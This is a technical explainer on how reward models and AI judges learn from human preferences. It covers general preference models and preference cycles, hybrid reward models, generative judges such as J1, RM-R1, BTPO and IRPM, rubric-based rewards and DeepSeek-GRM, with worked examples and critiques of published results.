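Take any $n$ answers to a prompt and any set of preference probabilities between them, excluding 0% and 100%. Zhang and colleagues prove that some set of vectors with $2n$ numbers each reproduces all the probabilities exactly, and that $n$ numbers each are enough when $n$ is even. Their proof of the first result writes the whole table of preferences into the vectors. Half of an answer's numbers identify the answer, and the other half list its log-odds against every other answer, divided by two. (The log-odds of a preference are the logarithm of $P/(1-P)$, which is the score that the model has to output.)

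The theorem shows that the formula can represent any pattern of preferences, but not that a language model can learn the right vectors from a limited set of comparisons, or that those vectors will predict preferences between new answers. The proof also uses longer vectors as the number of answers grows, whereas a real GPM's vectors have a fixed length. Representing every possible set of preferences among 100 answers takes 100 numbers per answer, and the largest vectors that Zhang and colleagues tested had eight.

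A fixed size also limits which patterns of wins the model can represent, even if the strength of each preference doesn't matter. In *A Theory of Tournament Representations*, Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir (2021) studied the same formula before its use in reward models, considering only which item in each pair wins. They proved that representing every possible pattern of wins among $n$ items takes at least $\sqrt{n}$ numbers per item, so 100 items need at least ten numbers each.

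Real preferences may be much simpler than the worst case. Rajkumar and colleagues examined 114 sets of real preferences, including votes for election candidates and rankings of sushi and cars, with 5 to 23 items in each. In 76 of the sets, two numbers per item were enough to predict the winner of every pair. Those 76 include any sets without cycles, so the result is only weak evidence of how well two numbers handle cycles in practice.

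Using more numbers per answer makes a model more flexible but gives it more to learn from the same data. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) illustrates this with a toy example in which every answer has a single true score, comparing a method that estimates those scores with one that estimates each pair's preference separately. For $K$ answers, the upper bound on the second method's error is about $\sqrt{K}$ times as large, or about four times as large for 16 answers, because the method does not pool information across comparisons. A GPM lies between these extremes, since all of an answer's comparisons help determine its vector. For 16 answers, a scalar model has to learn 15 score differences, a GPM with four numbers per answer has to learn at most 64 numbers, and a method that estimates every pair separately has to learn 120.

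### Why a winner cannot stand above a cycle in two dimensions

Suppose three flawed answers form a cycle, and a fourth answer, D, is clearly better than all of them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that a GPM with two numbers per answer cannot represent these preferences.

D beats only the answers whose vectors lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own, so it could beat all three flawed answers only if their vectors fit inside that half-circle. But answers inside a half-circle always form a ranking, because each one beats those further anticlockwise. The three flawed answers can form a cycle only if their vectors go all the way round the circle.

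In the example with vectors 120 degrees apart, the three vectors add up to zero, so D's scores against A, B and C add up to zero wherever D's vector points. For instance, if D's vector points 30 degrees clockwise of A's, D scores 0.5 against A, 0.5 against B and −1 against C. Making D's vector longer multiplies all three scores by the same factor, so D's loss to C grows along with its wins over A and B.

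Rajkumar and colleagues had already proved this in 2021, along with the reverse case, in which an item loses to every member of a cycle. They also showed that two numbers per item can represent any pattern of wins that contains neither.

With four numbers per response, the model can represent this cycle along with a response D that beats A, B and C. The first pair of numbers can encode the cycle, with D's pair set to zero. In the second pair, A, B and C share the same vector, and D's vector is a quarter-turn clockwise from it. If each response's full four-number vector has length 1 and both weights are 1, D beats each of the others 67% of the time, and each preference in the cycle is 61%.

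*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* also claims that for any fixed vector size, some cycle can't be represented together with an answer that beats all its members, but the proof doesn't establish this. It shows only that no vector can beat every member when the cycle is placed in the same positions in every pair of numbers, and the same cycle can be placed differently. In fact, the paper's own construction with four-number vectors can represent a cycle of any length and an answer that beats all its members.

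A weaker version of the claim is correct, because items in a larger group can beat one another in more complicated patterns than a simple circle. Rajkumar and colleagues prove that four numbers per item cannot represent a certain pattern among twelve items, in which one item beats all the others and the remaining eleven each win five of their ten comparisons with one another. They suspect that four numbers per item also cannot represent some pattern among only eight items.

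### Adding a scalar score

The remedy in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* is to give each answer a scalar reward as well as a vector. The paper calls the result the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC). Its score for a pair is

$$s(A\succ B)=\underbrace{r_A-r_B}_{\text{ranking}}\;+\;\underbrace{s_{\text{GPM}}(A\succ B)}_{\text{cycles}}.$$

One shared language model computes both parts, so $K$ answers need only $K$ runs. If D has a reward of 2, A, B and C each have a reward of 0, and D's vector is the same as A's, then D beats A 88% of the time, B 95% and C 76%. The cycle among A, B and C stays at 70.4%. The vectors have length 1, which limits the size of the second term, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. In practice the model clips rewards to a fixed range, so this works only if the range is wide enough.

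The design rests on a theorem from game theory: any set of pairwise scores splits in exactly one way into a ranking part and a cyclic part. An answer's reward in the ranking part is its average score against all the answers, including itself. The cyclic part is whatever remains, and it averages to zero for every answer. In the earlier example where 80% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 55% prefer A to C, the rewards come out at 0.53 for A, −0.33 for B and −0.20 for C:

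| Preference | Share of people | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 1.39 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| B over C | 60% | 0.41 | −0.12 | 0.53 |
| C over A | 45% | −0.20 | −0.73 | 0.53 |

Without the cyclic term, the rewards rank C above B, as the Bradley–Terry fit did. The term can therefore be useful even when nobody's preferences are cyclic.

A slightly larger GPM without the unit-length constraint could represent everything the hybrid can, because the hybrid's reward is equivalent to one more pair of numbers, $(r,1)$. The hybrid does make a ranking easier to learn, because one number is reserved for it from the start.

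The two terms match the two parts in the theorem only if the vectors of the answers to each prompt average to zero. An answer's average GPM score against a group equals its score against the group's average vector, so if that average is zero, the GPM term contributes nothing to the ranking. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* assumes that the vectors spread evenly in all directions, but its own measurements contradict this. In a hybrid trained from the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B, the average vector was about (0.13, −0.51).

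The length of that average is 0.53, on a scale where 0 fits the theory and 1 would mean that all the vectors were identical. The paper acknowledges that the GPM term may therefore contain some of the ranking. This means the learned reward is not a reliable measure of an answer's overall quality, and the size of the other term is not a reliable measure of how cyclic preferences are. Developers can separate the two terms cleanly after training. For each prompt, they subtract the average vector from each answer's vector and add the answer's score against that average to its reward. This doesn't change the model's predictions.

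### Tests on constructed cycles

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a GPM could learn cycles by building datasets from UltraFeedback, in which an AI judge rated several answers to each prompt for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three answers where A had a higher rating than B on one criterion, B had a higher rating than C on a second, and C had a higher rating than A on a third. They labelled each pair using only the criterion that fit the cycle. This produced four datasets of 216 to 363 examples, each using three of the four criteria. They trained both kinds of model from Gemma-2B for 50 passes through the data.

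| Criteria used to build the cycle | Bradley–Terry | GPM |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

The Bradley–Terry model reached more than 60% accuracy on three of the datasets, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as behaving like a random guess. A scalar model ranks the answers, so it can get at most two of the three preferences in a cycle of three answers right, which limits its accuracy on complete cycles to 67%.

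The GPM's perfect scores show that it can fit cycles, but they are weak evidence that it can predict cycles in new data. The test pairs came from the training dataset, although Zhang and colleagues say they were different from the pairs used for training. The model also made 50 passes through only a few hundred examples, so it could easily have memorised them.

The cycles appear because the criterion changes from one pair to the next, not because the labels come from anyone with cyclic preferences. Zhang and colleagues offer two further examples from UltraFeedback to show that cycles can occur without changing the criteria, but the ratings do not support them. In one, three answers describe the history of an arts centre in Mississippi. Each answer's four ratings add up to 14 for A, 13 for B and 17 for C, which ranks C first, A second and B third. Zhang and colleagues explain the supposed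 cycle by saying that some evaluators might prefer B to C while others might prefer C to A.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* uses a similar method to test the case where one answer beats every answer in a cycle. It takes three answers that form a cycle and adds a fourth that is rated higher than all of them on the chosen criteria. Three of the six pairs include the fourth answer, and the other three make up the cycle.

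The models learned in two stages. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75%, the level a model reaches by always picking the winner and guessing within the cycle. It then rose towards 100% as the models learned the cycle. A GPM with two numbers per answer failed to capture the cycle, as expected from the geometry. The hybrids completed the first stage faster than a GPM with four numbers and finished with higher accuracy. Since four numbers are enough to represent a winner above a three-answer cycle, the larger GPM's lower accuracy suggests that it had trouble learning the right vectors.

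## How does a language model produce a pairwise verdict?

A language model can judge two answers together either as a classifier, which outputs the probability that one beats the other, or as a generative judge, which writes out its reasoning and then names a winner. Both kinds of judge can check one answer against the other, unlike Bradley–Terry reward models and GPMs.

### Classifiers that read both answers

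In *LLM-Blender*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) introduced PairRanker, the design behind PairRM, to pick the best output from eleven language models. They argued that good answers often differ only slightly, and that even people find it hard to rate an answer without seeing the alternative.

PairRanker reads the prompt and both answers as one text, with a marker before each part. A small network turns the model's representations of the two answers into two scores, and the difference between them is the model's confidence that the first answer is better. Each score depends on both answers, so answer A can score 2 when compared with B and 0 when compared with C. Jiang and colleagues trained PairRanker on automatic measures of how closely each answer matched a reference answer, not on human preferences.

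Munos and colleagues trained a similar classifier on human comparisons of summaries. They tell the model it is an expert rater, show it a text and two summaries, and ask it to output 1 or 2. They then take its raw output for one arbitrarily chosen token, without having it write an answer, and apply the logistic function to get a probability. The training loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with the raw output in place of the difference between two rewards. With 3 billion parameters and about 93,000 training comparisons, the classifier reached a peak accuracy of about 78%, compared with 76% for a scalar reward model of the same size.

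### Judges that write before they choose

A generative judge keeps the language model's ordinary output layer and produces text. The prompt for J1, a family of judges that Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained at Meta, asks for evaluation criteria, a detailed comparison and, where helpful, the judge's own answer to the question. The verdict comes last, in a fixed format. Here is an invented judgement with a shortened prompt of this kind:

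| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Decide which answer serves the user better. Write your reasoning first, including your criteria and, if useful, your own solution. Ignore the order and length of the answers. End with "Verdict: A" or "Verdict: B". |
| Question | How many days after 20 February 2024 was 5 March 2024? |
| Answer A | 13 days. February has 28 days, which leaves 8 after the 20th, and March adds 5. |
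| Answer B | 14 days. |
| Judgement | The question has one correct answer, so correctness matters most. The answers differ by a day, so they may assume different lengths for February. 2024 was a leap year, so there were 9 days left in February after the 20th. Adding 5 gives 14. Answer A shows its working but starts from the wrong length. Answer B shows no working but is right. Verdict: B |
| Extracted verdict | B |

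A program finds the last line and returns B. If the dataset also lists the second answer as the winner, the judgement counts as correct, whatever the quality of the reasoning.

A single judgement gives a winner but no probability. The judge samples its words at random, so another run on the same pair might miss the leap year and choose A. The judge's probability of preferring B is the share of runs that would choose B, which developers can estimate by running it many times.

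*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that has the judge first classify the request as reasoning or chat. For reasoning tasks, such as mathematics and coding, the judge solves the problem itself before comparing the answers. For chat, it writes a list of weighted criteria and applies them.

### Training from the winner alone

A preference dataset contains no written judgements for the judge to imitate. Developers can sample several judgements of each pair from the judge, keep those that name the right winner, and train the judge to reproduce them. However, a judge that guesses is right half the time, so this filter keeps many judgements with bad reasoning. It also discards every pair that the judge always gets wrong, though these are the pairs the judge most needs to learn from.

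Some developers also use the wrong judgements. EvalPlanner, a judge from early 2025, learned from pairs of judgements through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better text in each pair relative to the worse one.

J1 and RM-R1 use reinforcement learning instead, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each pair of answers, J1 samples five judgements and gives each a reward of 1 if it names the right winner and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If three of the five judgements are right, each correct one gets +0.82 and each wrong one gets −1.22. Training then makes the words of the correct judgements more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all five are right or all five are wrong, every value is zero and the pair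 provides no training signal.

RM-R1 assigns wrong verdicts a reward of −1 instead of 0. Under GRPO this should make no difference, because subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation cancels the change. Whitehouse and colleagues tried adding a negative reward and found small changes on most benchmarks, but a drop of 6 points on one with 205 pairs. Much of that drop is probably due to chance, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences between judges.

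The J1 training set has 22,000 pairs and no human preferences. For ordinary chat requests, a language model wrote the losing answer in response to an altered version of the request. For mathematics problems, the losing answer reached the wrong result. EvalPlanner used the same data, so comparing the two judges is a fairly direct way to compare reinforcement learning with DPO. The table shows accuracy for the versions built on Llama 3.3 70B. PPE is the benchmark from Frick and colleagues' study of reward models, and RM-Bench tests whether a judge detects subtle errors and ignores style.

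| Judge | PPE, human preferences | PPE, correctness | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B with a prompt only | 65.9% | 65.7% | 85.4% | 69.5% |
| EvalPlanner (DPO) | 65.6% | 70.2% | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| J1 (reinforcement learning) | 66.3% | 72.9% | 93.3% | 82.7% |

Training improved J1 a great deal on every benchmark except the one made of real human preferences, where it gained only 0.4 points. This may be because the losing answers in its training data contain an error or respond to the wrong request, which teaches the judge to find mistakes but little about which of two sound answers people prefer. Training with DPO also gave most of the improvement, and reinforcement learning added at most 3 points to that.

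For RM-R1, Chen and colleagues put another stage before reinforcement learning. They told a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o3, which answer had won and asked it to write a justification. They then trained the judge to imitate about 8,700 of these. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the stages affected RewardBench accuracy as follows:

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.5% |
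| The same, with written criteria or solutions | 90.1% |
| The same, with requests sorted by type | 90.8% |
| The same, after imitating the stronger model | 91.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, although it produced two-thirds of the total gain. Imitation may matter more for stability. The reward dropped sharply near the end of training in a run that used a smaller model and skipped imitation.

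They also tested whether the writing itself helps, by training the same base model on the same data to output only the verdict. On RewardBench this version was almost as good, at 90.9%. The gap was larger on RM-Bench (75.4% against 79.1%) and larger still on a third benchmark, RMB (65.9% against 73.0%).

Nearly all of this work is about judging finished answers. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) says reasoning judges are still under-explored for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps.

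### Bradley–Terry Policy Optimization

Rewarding a judge for correct verdicts trains it towards different probabilities than fitting the Bradley–Terry model does. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B, and a judge names A with probability $q$. Its average reward is $0.7q+0.3(1-q)$, which is highest when $q=1$. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability that A is preferred is 0.7. So the verdict reward pushes a judge towards always naming the majority's choice, and its probabilities stop reflecting the size of the majority.

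In *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, Feng, He and colleagues (2026) keep the Bradley–Terry likelihood and work out how to maximise it when the judge writes its reasoning first. In their method, BTPO, the judge evaluates each answer separately. It writes a short evaluation, which they call a thought, and is then asked whether the answer is good. A program reads the probability that the judge's next word would be "Yes", without having the judge write a reply.

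That probability depends on the thought $o$, which the judge samples at random. An answer's strength $p$ is the average over all the thoughts the judge might have written:

$$p(y)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,y)}\big[\pi(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,o)\big],\qquad P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\frac{p_c}{p_c+p_r}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the judge, and $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the strengths of the chosen and rejected answers. The second formula is Bradley and Terry's original one, with the average probability of "Yes" as the strength. Because a strength cannot exceed 1, the judge can predict a strong preference only by giving the rejected answer a low strength. For a 90% preference, that strength has to be 0.11 or less, even if both answers are good.

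The dataset doesn't contain the thoughts, so the loss, $-\log P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)$, involves averages over unobserved text. The standard way to handle hidden steps is to replace the logarithm of an average with the average of the logarithms, which is never larger, and so maximise a lower bound on the log-likelihood. This fails here because the probability also has averages in its denominator. Making the replacement there raises the estimate, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

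Feng and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient directly. (The gradient, written $\nabla$, gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters.) Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\frac{p_r}{p_c+p_r}\,\big(\nabla\log p_c-\nabla\log p_r\big).$$

The fraction in front is the same factor that sets the size of the push in an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model: one minus the probability assigned to the annotator's choice. Feng and colleagues call it the misalignment weight. (One of their printed formulas has $p_c$ on top, which contradicts their own derivation.)

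To estimate the rest, the judge samples $n$ thoughts about each answer, and

$$\nabla\log p\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,o_i)+\nabla\log\pi(o_i\mid x,y)\big),\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,o_i)}{\sum_{j}\pi(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,o_j)}.$$

The first term in the brackets changes how the judge rates an answer after a given thought, and the second changes which thoughts the judge writes. Each thought is weighted in proportion to the probability of "Yes" that followed it.

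For example, suppose four thoughts about the chosen answer lead to probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and four about the rejected answer lead to 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The strengths are 0.6 and 0.4, so the judge gives the annotator's choice a 60% chance and the misalignment weight is 0.4. The most favourable thought about the chosen answer has $w=0.9/2.4=0.375$, so training makes it more likely, with a push of 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.15. Training makes the most favourable thought about the rejected answer less likely, with a push of 0.175.

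The estimate approaches the exact value only as the number of thoughts grows, and Feng and colleagues use four. They also use the weights $w_i$ as GRPO rewards when updating the thoughts. GRPO recentres and rescales these rewards, so training follows the derived gradient only approximately.

They tested BTPO on four small base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and three kinds of preference data. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, where GRAM is a pairwise model that names a winner without reasoning:

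| Method | Helpful and harmless | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 67.4% | 63.4% | 80.4% |
| GRAM | 67.1% | 50.0% | 71.9% |
| Pairwise judge, verdict reward | 65.3% | 53.4% | 50.2% |
| Pointwise judge, verdict reward | 58.7% | 50.0% | 58.4% |
| BTPO | 72.2% | 65.2% | 84.2% |

BTPO came first in all twelve combinations of base model and dataset, and beat the Bradley–Terry model by about 3 points on average. Many of the individual gaps are small for test sets of 784 to 1,000 pairs, but all favor BTPO.

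The results for judges trained on verdict rewards are harder to interpret. Many of these judges score at or near 50%, which is what guessing would score, and Feng and colleagues report any lower score as 50%. They attribute the low scores to the training objective. However, the published 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge also got only 55% on their mathematics pairs, while Chen and colleagues report 85% on RewardBench for their 7-billion-parameter judge. Feng and colleagues' prompt for pairwise judges leaves out the detailed instructions that RM-R1 trained with, which may account for some of the difference. Their results are good evidence that BTPO works for small models without a preparatory imitation stage. They only weakly support the broader claim that verdict rewards fail in general.

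The best evidence for the Bradley–Terry part of the method is the loss of accuracy when it is removed. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, dropping the misalignment weight cut accuracy from 70.5% to 59.1% on helpfulness and harmlessness, and from 81.6% to 62.1% on mathematics. Training the thoughts also mattered, because a Bradley–Terry model that read thoughts written in advance by the untrained model did no better than one without thoughts on helpfulness and harmlessness, and less than a point better on the other two datasets.

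### IRPM: scoring answers singly after training on pairs

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version of J1 that scores one answer at a time, from 0 to 10. The judge receives a reward of 1 if the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one. Both judgements share that reward, so a sensible critique of one answer goes unrewarded if a bad critique of the other puts the scores in the wrong order.

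In *IRPM* (first posted in January 2026 as *IRPO*), Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) train a judge to read one answer, write a critique and give a score, so it can judge answers without having to compare every pair. During training, the judge writes four critiques of the chosen answer and four of the rejected one. Each critique earns a reward based on how its score compares with the scores in the other group.

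Song and colleagues start from a version of Bradley–Terry in which scores are random:

$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(s_c-s_r)\big],$$

where $s_c$ and $s_r$ are scores from independently sampled critiques of the two answers. With four critiques of each, they estimate this by averaging over all 16 combinations. The obvious reward for a critique of the chosen answer is its average of $\sigma(s_c-s_r)$ over the four rejected scores. They tried this, and training collapsed.

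Suppose the chosen answer's critiques give scores of 8, 7, 6 and 4, and the rejected answer's give 7, 5, 5 and 3. The rewards for the chosen answer's critiques are then 0.91, 0.81, 0.67 and 0.33. An 8 gets a higher reward than a 7, and a 10 would get a higher one still, so the judge learns to give extreme scores even when it already ranks the two answers correctly. GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation within each group, so even tiny differences between rewards close to 1 lead to full-sized updates. In an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the gradient shrinks once the ranking is correct. BTPO's misalignment weight preserves this effect, and BTPO also performed badly without the weight.

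The version that worked best, IRPM-Mean, uses a cruder reward. A critique of the chosen answer gets +1 if its score is above the rejected group's average, and a critique of the rejected answer gets +1 if its score is below the chosen group's average. Otherwise, the critique gets −1. In the example, the chosen group's average is 6.25 and the rejected group's is 5, so the chosen answer's scores of 8, 7 and 6 get +1 and the 4 gets −1. Of the rejected answer's scores, only the 7 gets −1. When all four critiques in a group get +1, their rewards are equal and the updates stop.

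The training data comes from HelpSteer3, in which people also rated how strongly they preferred the winner. Song and colleagues discard the weaker preferences, which leaves about 21,000 pairs, and require the score to clear the other group's average by an extra point when the preference is strongest. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, changed as follows:

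| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 74.0% |
| No extra point for the strongest preferences | 72.9% |
| Score only, no written critique | 71.6% |
| Two critiques per answer instead of four | 71.6% |
| Weak preferences kept in the data | 70.7% |

With a 32-billion-parameter base model and the same training pairs, IRPM averaged 77.1% on these two benchmarks, compared with 71.6% for a Bradley–Terry reward model and 77.7% for a pairwise generative judge. So IRPM had most of the pairwise judge's advantage over the scalar model, even though it sees only one answer at a time. PaTaRM, another method from 2026, also trains a single-answer judge from pairs.

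### What each judge keeps of Bradley–Terry

"Generative" describes how a judge produces its output, and "Bradley–Terry" describes how scores relate to preferences, so a judge can be both.

| Judge | Reads | Source of the preference | What it keeps of Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues' classifier | Both answers | Logistic function of one output | The loss, but no score for each answer |
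| J1 and RM-R1, pairwise | Both answers | A written verdict | Only the training data, which says who won |
| BTPO | One answer | Ratio of two strengths | The formula, the likelihood and one strength per answer |
| IRPM-Mean | One answer | Comparison of written scores | Scores for single answers, but not the likelihood |

A judge that reads both answers can produce a preference cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, because its verdicts on two of the pairs don't constrain its verdict on the third. BTPO cannot produce a cycle, however good its reasoning, because it reduces each answer to a single number for its strength.

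IRPM is less clear-cut because averaging its scores can remove a cycle in its preferences. Suppose its critiques give answer A scores of 2, 4 and 9 equally often, B scores of 1, 6 and 8, and C scores of 3, 5 and 7. If we compare one random score for each answer, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Song and colleagues' formula with the logistic function gives a weaker cycle, with preferences of 50.3%, 53.0% and 53.0%. But developers usually average several scores to make the judge more accurate, and all three answers average 5. Averaging therefore produces a three-way tie, as does fitting a Bradley–Terry model.

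## How are responses judged against a rubric?

A language model checks an answer against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, and the results become a score for that answer or a preference between two answers. J1 and RM-R1 write criteria during each judgement, whereas a rubric is a separate text that developers can read, edit and apply to every answer to a prompt.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The two criteria with the highest weight, 5, require the answer to apply a dosing formula and to recommend about 150 milliequivalents. A criterion with weight 4 covers explaining why doctors correct only part of the imbalance at first, and one with weight 2 covers interpreting a test result.

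### Where the criteria come from

Experts write the rubrics for some benchmarks. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Each professional task in *Xpertbench* (2026) has 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints. Expert rubrics are too expensive for most training sets, so developers usually have a language model write one for each prompt.

Gunjal and colleagues gave the model a reference answer along with each question. A rubric written this way inherits mistakes from its sources. For example, one science question mentions "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers", and one criterion in its rubric is that the answer explains how "immulcifiers" affect solubility.

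To compare sources of criteria, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with different rewards and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench prompts:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
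| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics based on a reference answer worked about as well as the physicians' rubrics. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer were only 0.3 points better than an overall score from a judge that could see the reference answer, though Gunjal and colleagues call this difference significant. HealthBench grades answers against rubrics, so it may favour policies trained on rubrics.

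Developers can also extract criteria from preference data. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) does this for generated images. For each labelled pair, a model writes five candidate rubrics that explain why people preferred one image. The method then checks whether a judge using each rubric picks the same winner, and discards any rubric that keeps failing after several rewrites. The model merges the remaining rubrics into one, which the judge uses for every prompt in that task. This raised the accuracy of three judges by 1.7 to 6.3 points. The check is weak, though, because it tests each rubric on the same pair the rubric was written to explain, so a criterion that fits the pair by accident will pass.

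### From criteria to a score or a preference

The simplest method checks each criterion separately and adds up the weights of those the answer meets:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights to 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

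Alternatively, the judge can read the whole rubric and give the answer one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way. The importance labels seem to matter little, since removing them changed the policy's HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

Both methods are pointwise, but a rubric can also guide a pairwise comparison. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the judge compares two answers on each criterion $j$ and gives a verdict $v_j$ from −2 (the first is much worse) to 2 (the first is much better). A program then computes the weighted average of the verdicts.

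Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn from an oven, and the rubric has four criteria with weights that add up to 10:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Verdict on A against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn with running water | 4 | Pass: "run it under the tap" | Pass: "20 minutes under cool running water" | −1 |
| Says to cover the burn loosely | 2 | Fail | Pass | −1 |
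| Says when to see a doctor | 2 | Pass | Fail | +1 |
| Does not recommend ice or butter | 2 | Pass | Pass | 0 |
| **Result** | | **8 out of 10** | **8 out of 10** | **−0.4: B is better** |

The totals tie, but the direct comparison favours B. The second and third criteria cancel out under both methods. The first criterion decides the direct comparison, because both answers pass it but B is more useful. If the judge compared only passes and failures, the direct comparison would also tie, because its result would equal the difference between the two totals. A criterion that asked for 20 minutes of cooling would separate the answers too, but the rubric's writer would have to think of it in advance.

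Ties are common when a judge scores answers one at a time. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers without a rubric. When it scored each answer from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied, partly because it used only about 20 different scores. When it compared the answers directly, 3.9% tied. On the pairs where the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time.

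Using the same judge model for both methods, Jia and colleagues reached 90.7% accuracy on RewardBench 2 with pairwise judging and 86.1% with pointwise judging. Their pairwise judge reads both answers before writing the criteria, so that the rubric covers the points on which the answers differ. When it wrote the criteria from the prompt alone, its accuracy fell to 86.2%. Nearly all of the pairwise advantage on this benchmark therefore came from fitting the criteria to the pair, rather than from comparing the answers on criteria chosen in advance.

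Evidence from other fields is mixed. *WebDevJudge* (2025), on judging websites, found that comparing sites in pairs clearly beat grading them one at a time, and that pairwise comparison worked about equally well with a rubric or a simple rating scale. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes a study in which attorneys' pairwise judgements recovered the order of quality almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely recovered it. In another study, of US law exams, a pairwise judge with a rubric only matched ordinary rubric grading.

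Writing new criteria for each pair can produce a preference cycle even when each comparison is reasonable, as in Zhang and colleagues' constructed datasets. A fixed rubric with a weighted sum cannot produce such a cycle.

### DeepSeek-GRM: principles, critiques and repeated sampling

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-GRM from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The model reads the prompt and all the answers, writes its own criteria (called principles) to suit them, critiques the answers and scores each one from 1 to 10. The principles and each answer's score can therefore depend on which other answers are present.

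Before training it, Liu and colleagues tested whether principles help existing models:

| Judge and test | No principles | Its own principles | Filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, difficult chat | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o, instruction following | 56.0% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 2, difficult chat | 59.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 2, instruction following | 56.1% | 55.8% | 57.3% |

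GPT-4o's own principles made almost no difference to its accuracy. To get the filtered set, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write principles and score the answers four times, then kept the principles that led it to pick the right winner. This filter appears to use the test items' correct labels, so the last column probably overstates what better principles could achieve on new prompts.

The developers then trained DeepSeek-GRM to write useful principles, in two stages. In the first, called rejection sampling, the model learned to imitate those of its own judgements that gave the best answer the highest score. The developers left out sets of answers that the model judged correctly every time, because these were too easy. Because the model rarely judged some other sets correctly, they also collected judgements with the best answer named in the prompt. With this hint, the model sometimes cut its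 reasoning short, especially on reasoning tasks.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. As in RM-R1, the reward is +1 or −1, depending only on whether the judgement picks the best answer. Training therefore makes a principle more likely only if it tends to lead to correct scores.

A version trained only on general instructions averaged 66.1% across the benchmarks. Reinforcement learning alone raised the average to 68.7%, and both stages together raised it to 69.9%. This was slightly higher than scalar and pairwise models that Liu and colleagues trained from the same base. Without principles, the fully trained model averaged 67.5%.

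To improve accuracy further, developers can sample several judgements and add up each answer's scores. The total has more possible values than a single score, which makes ties less likely. A second model, the meta reward model, filters out poor judgements. It is a scalar model that reads a judgement and estimates how likely it is to be correct, and only the better half of the judgements count. Here is an invented example with four judgements of two answers:

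| Judgement | Score for A | Score for B | Meta reward model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.3 |
| **Total of all four** | **22** | **26** | |
| **Total of the best two** | **15** | **12** | |

All four judgements together favour B, but the two most reliable ones favour A. Liu and colleagues report these average accuracies:

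| Number of judgements | Sum of all | Sum after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | – |
| 8 | 70.6% | 72.0% |
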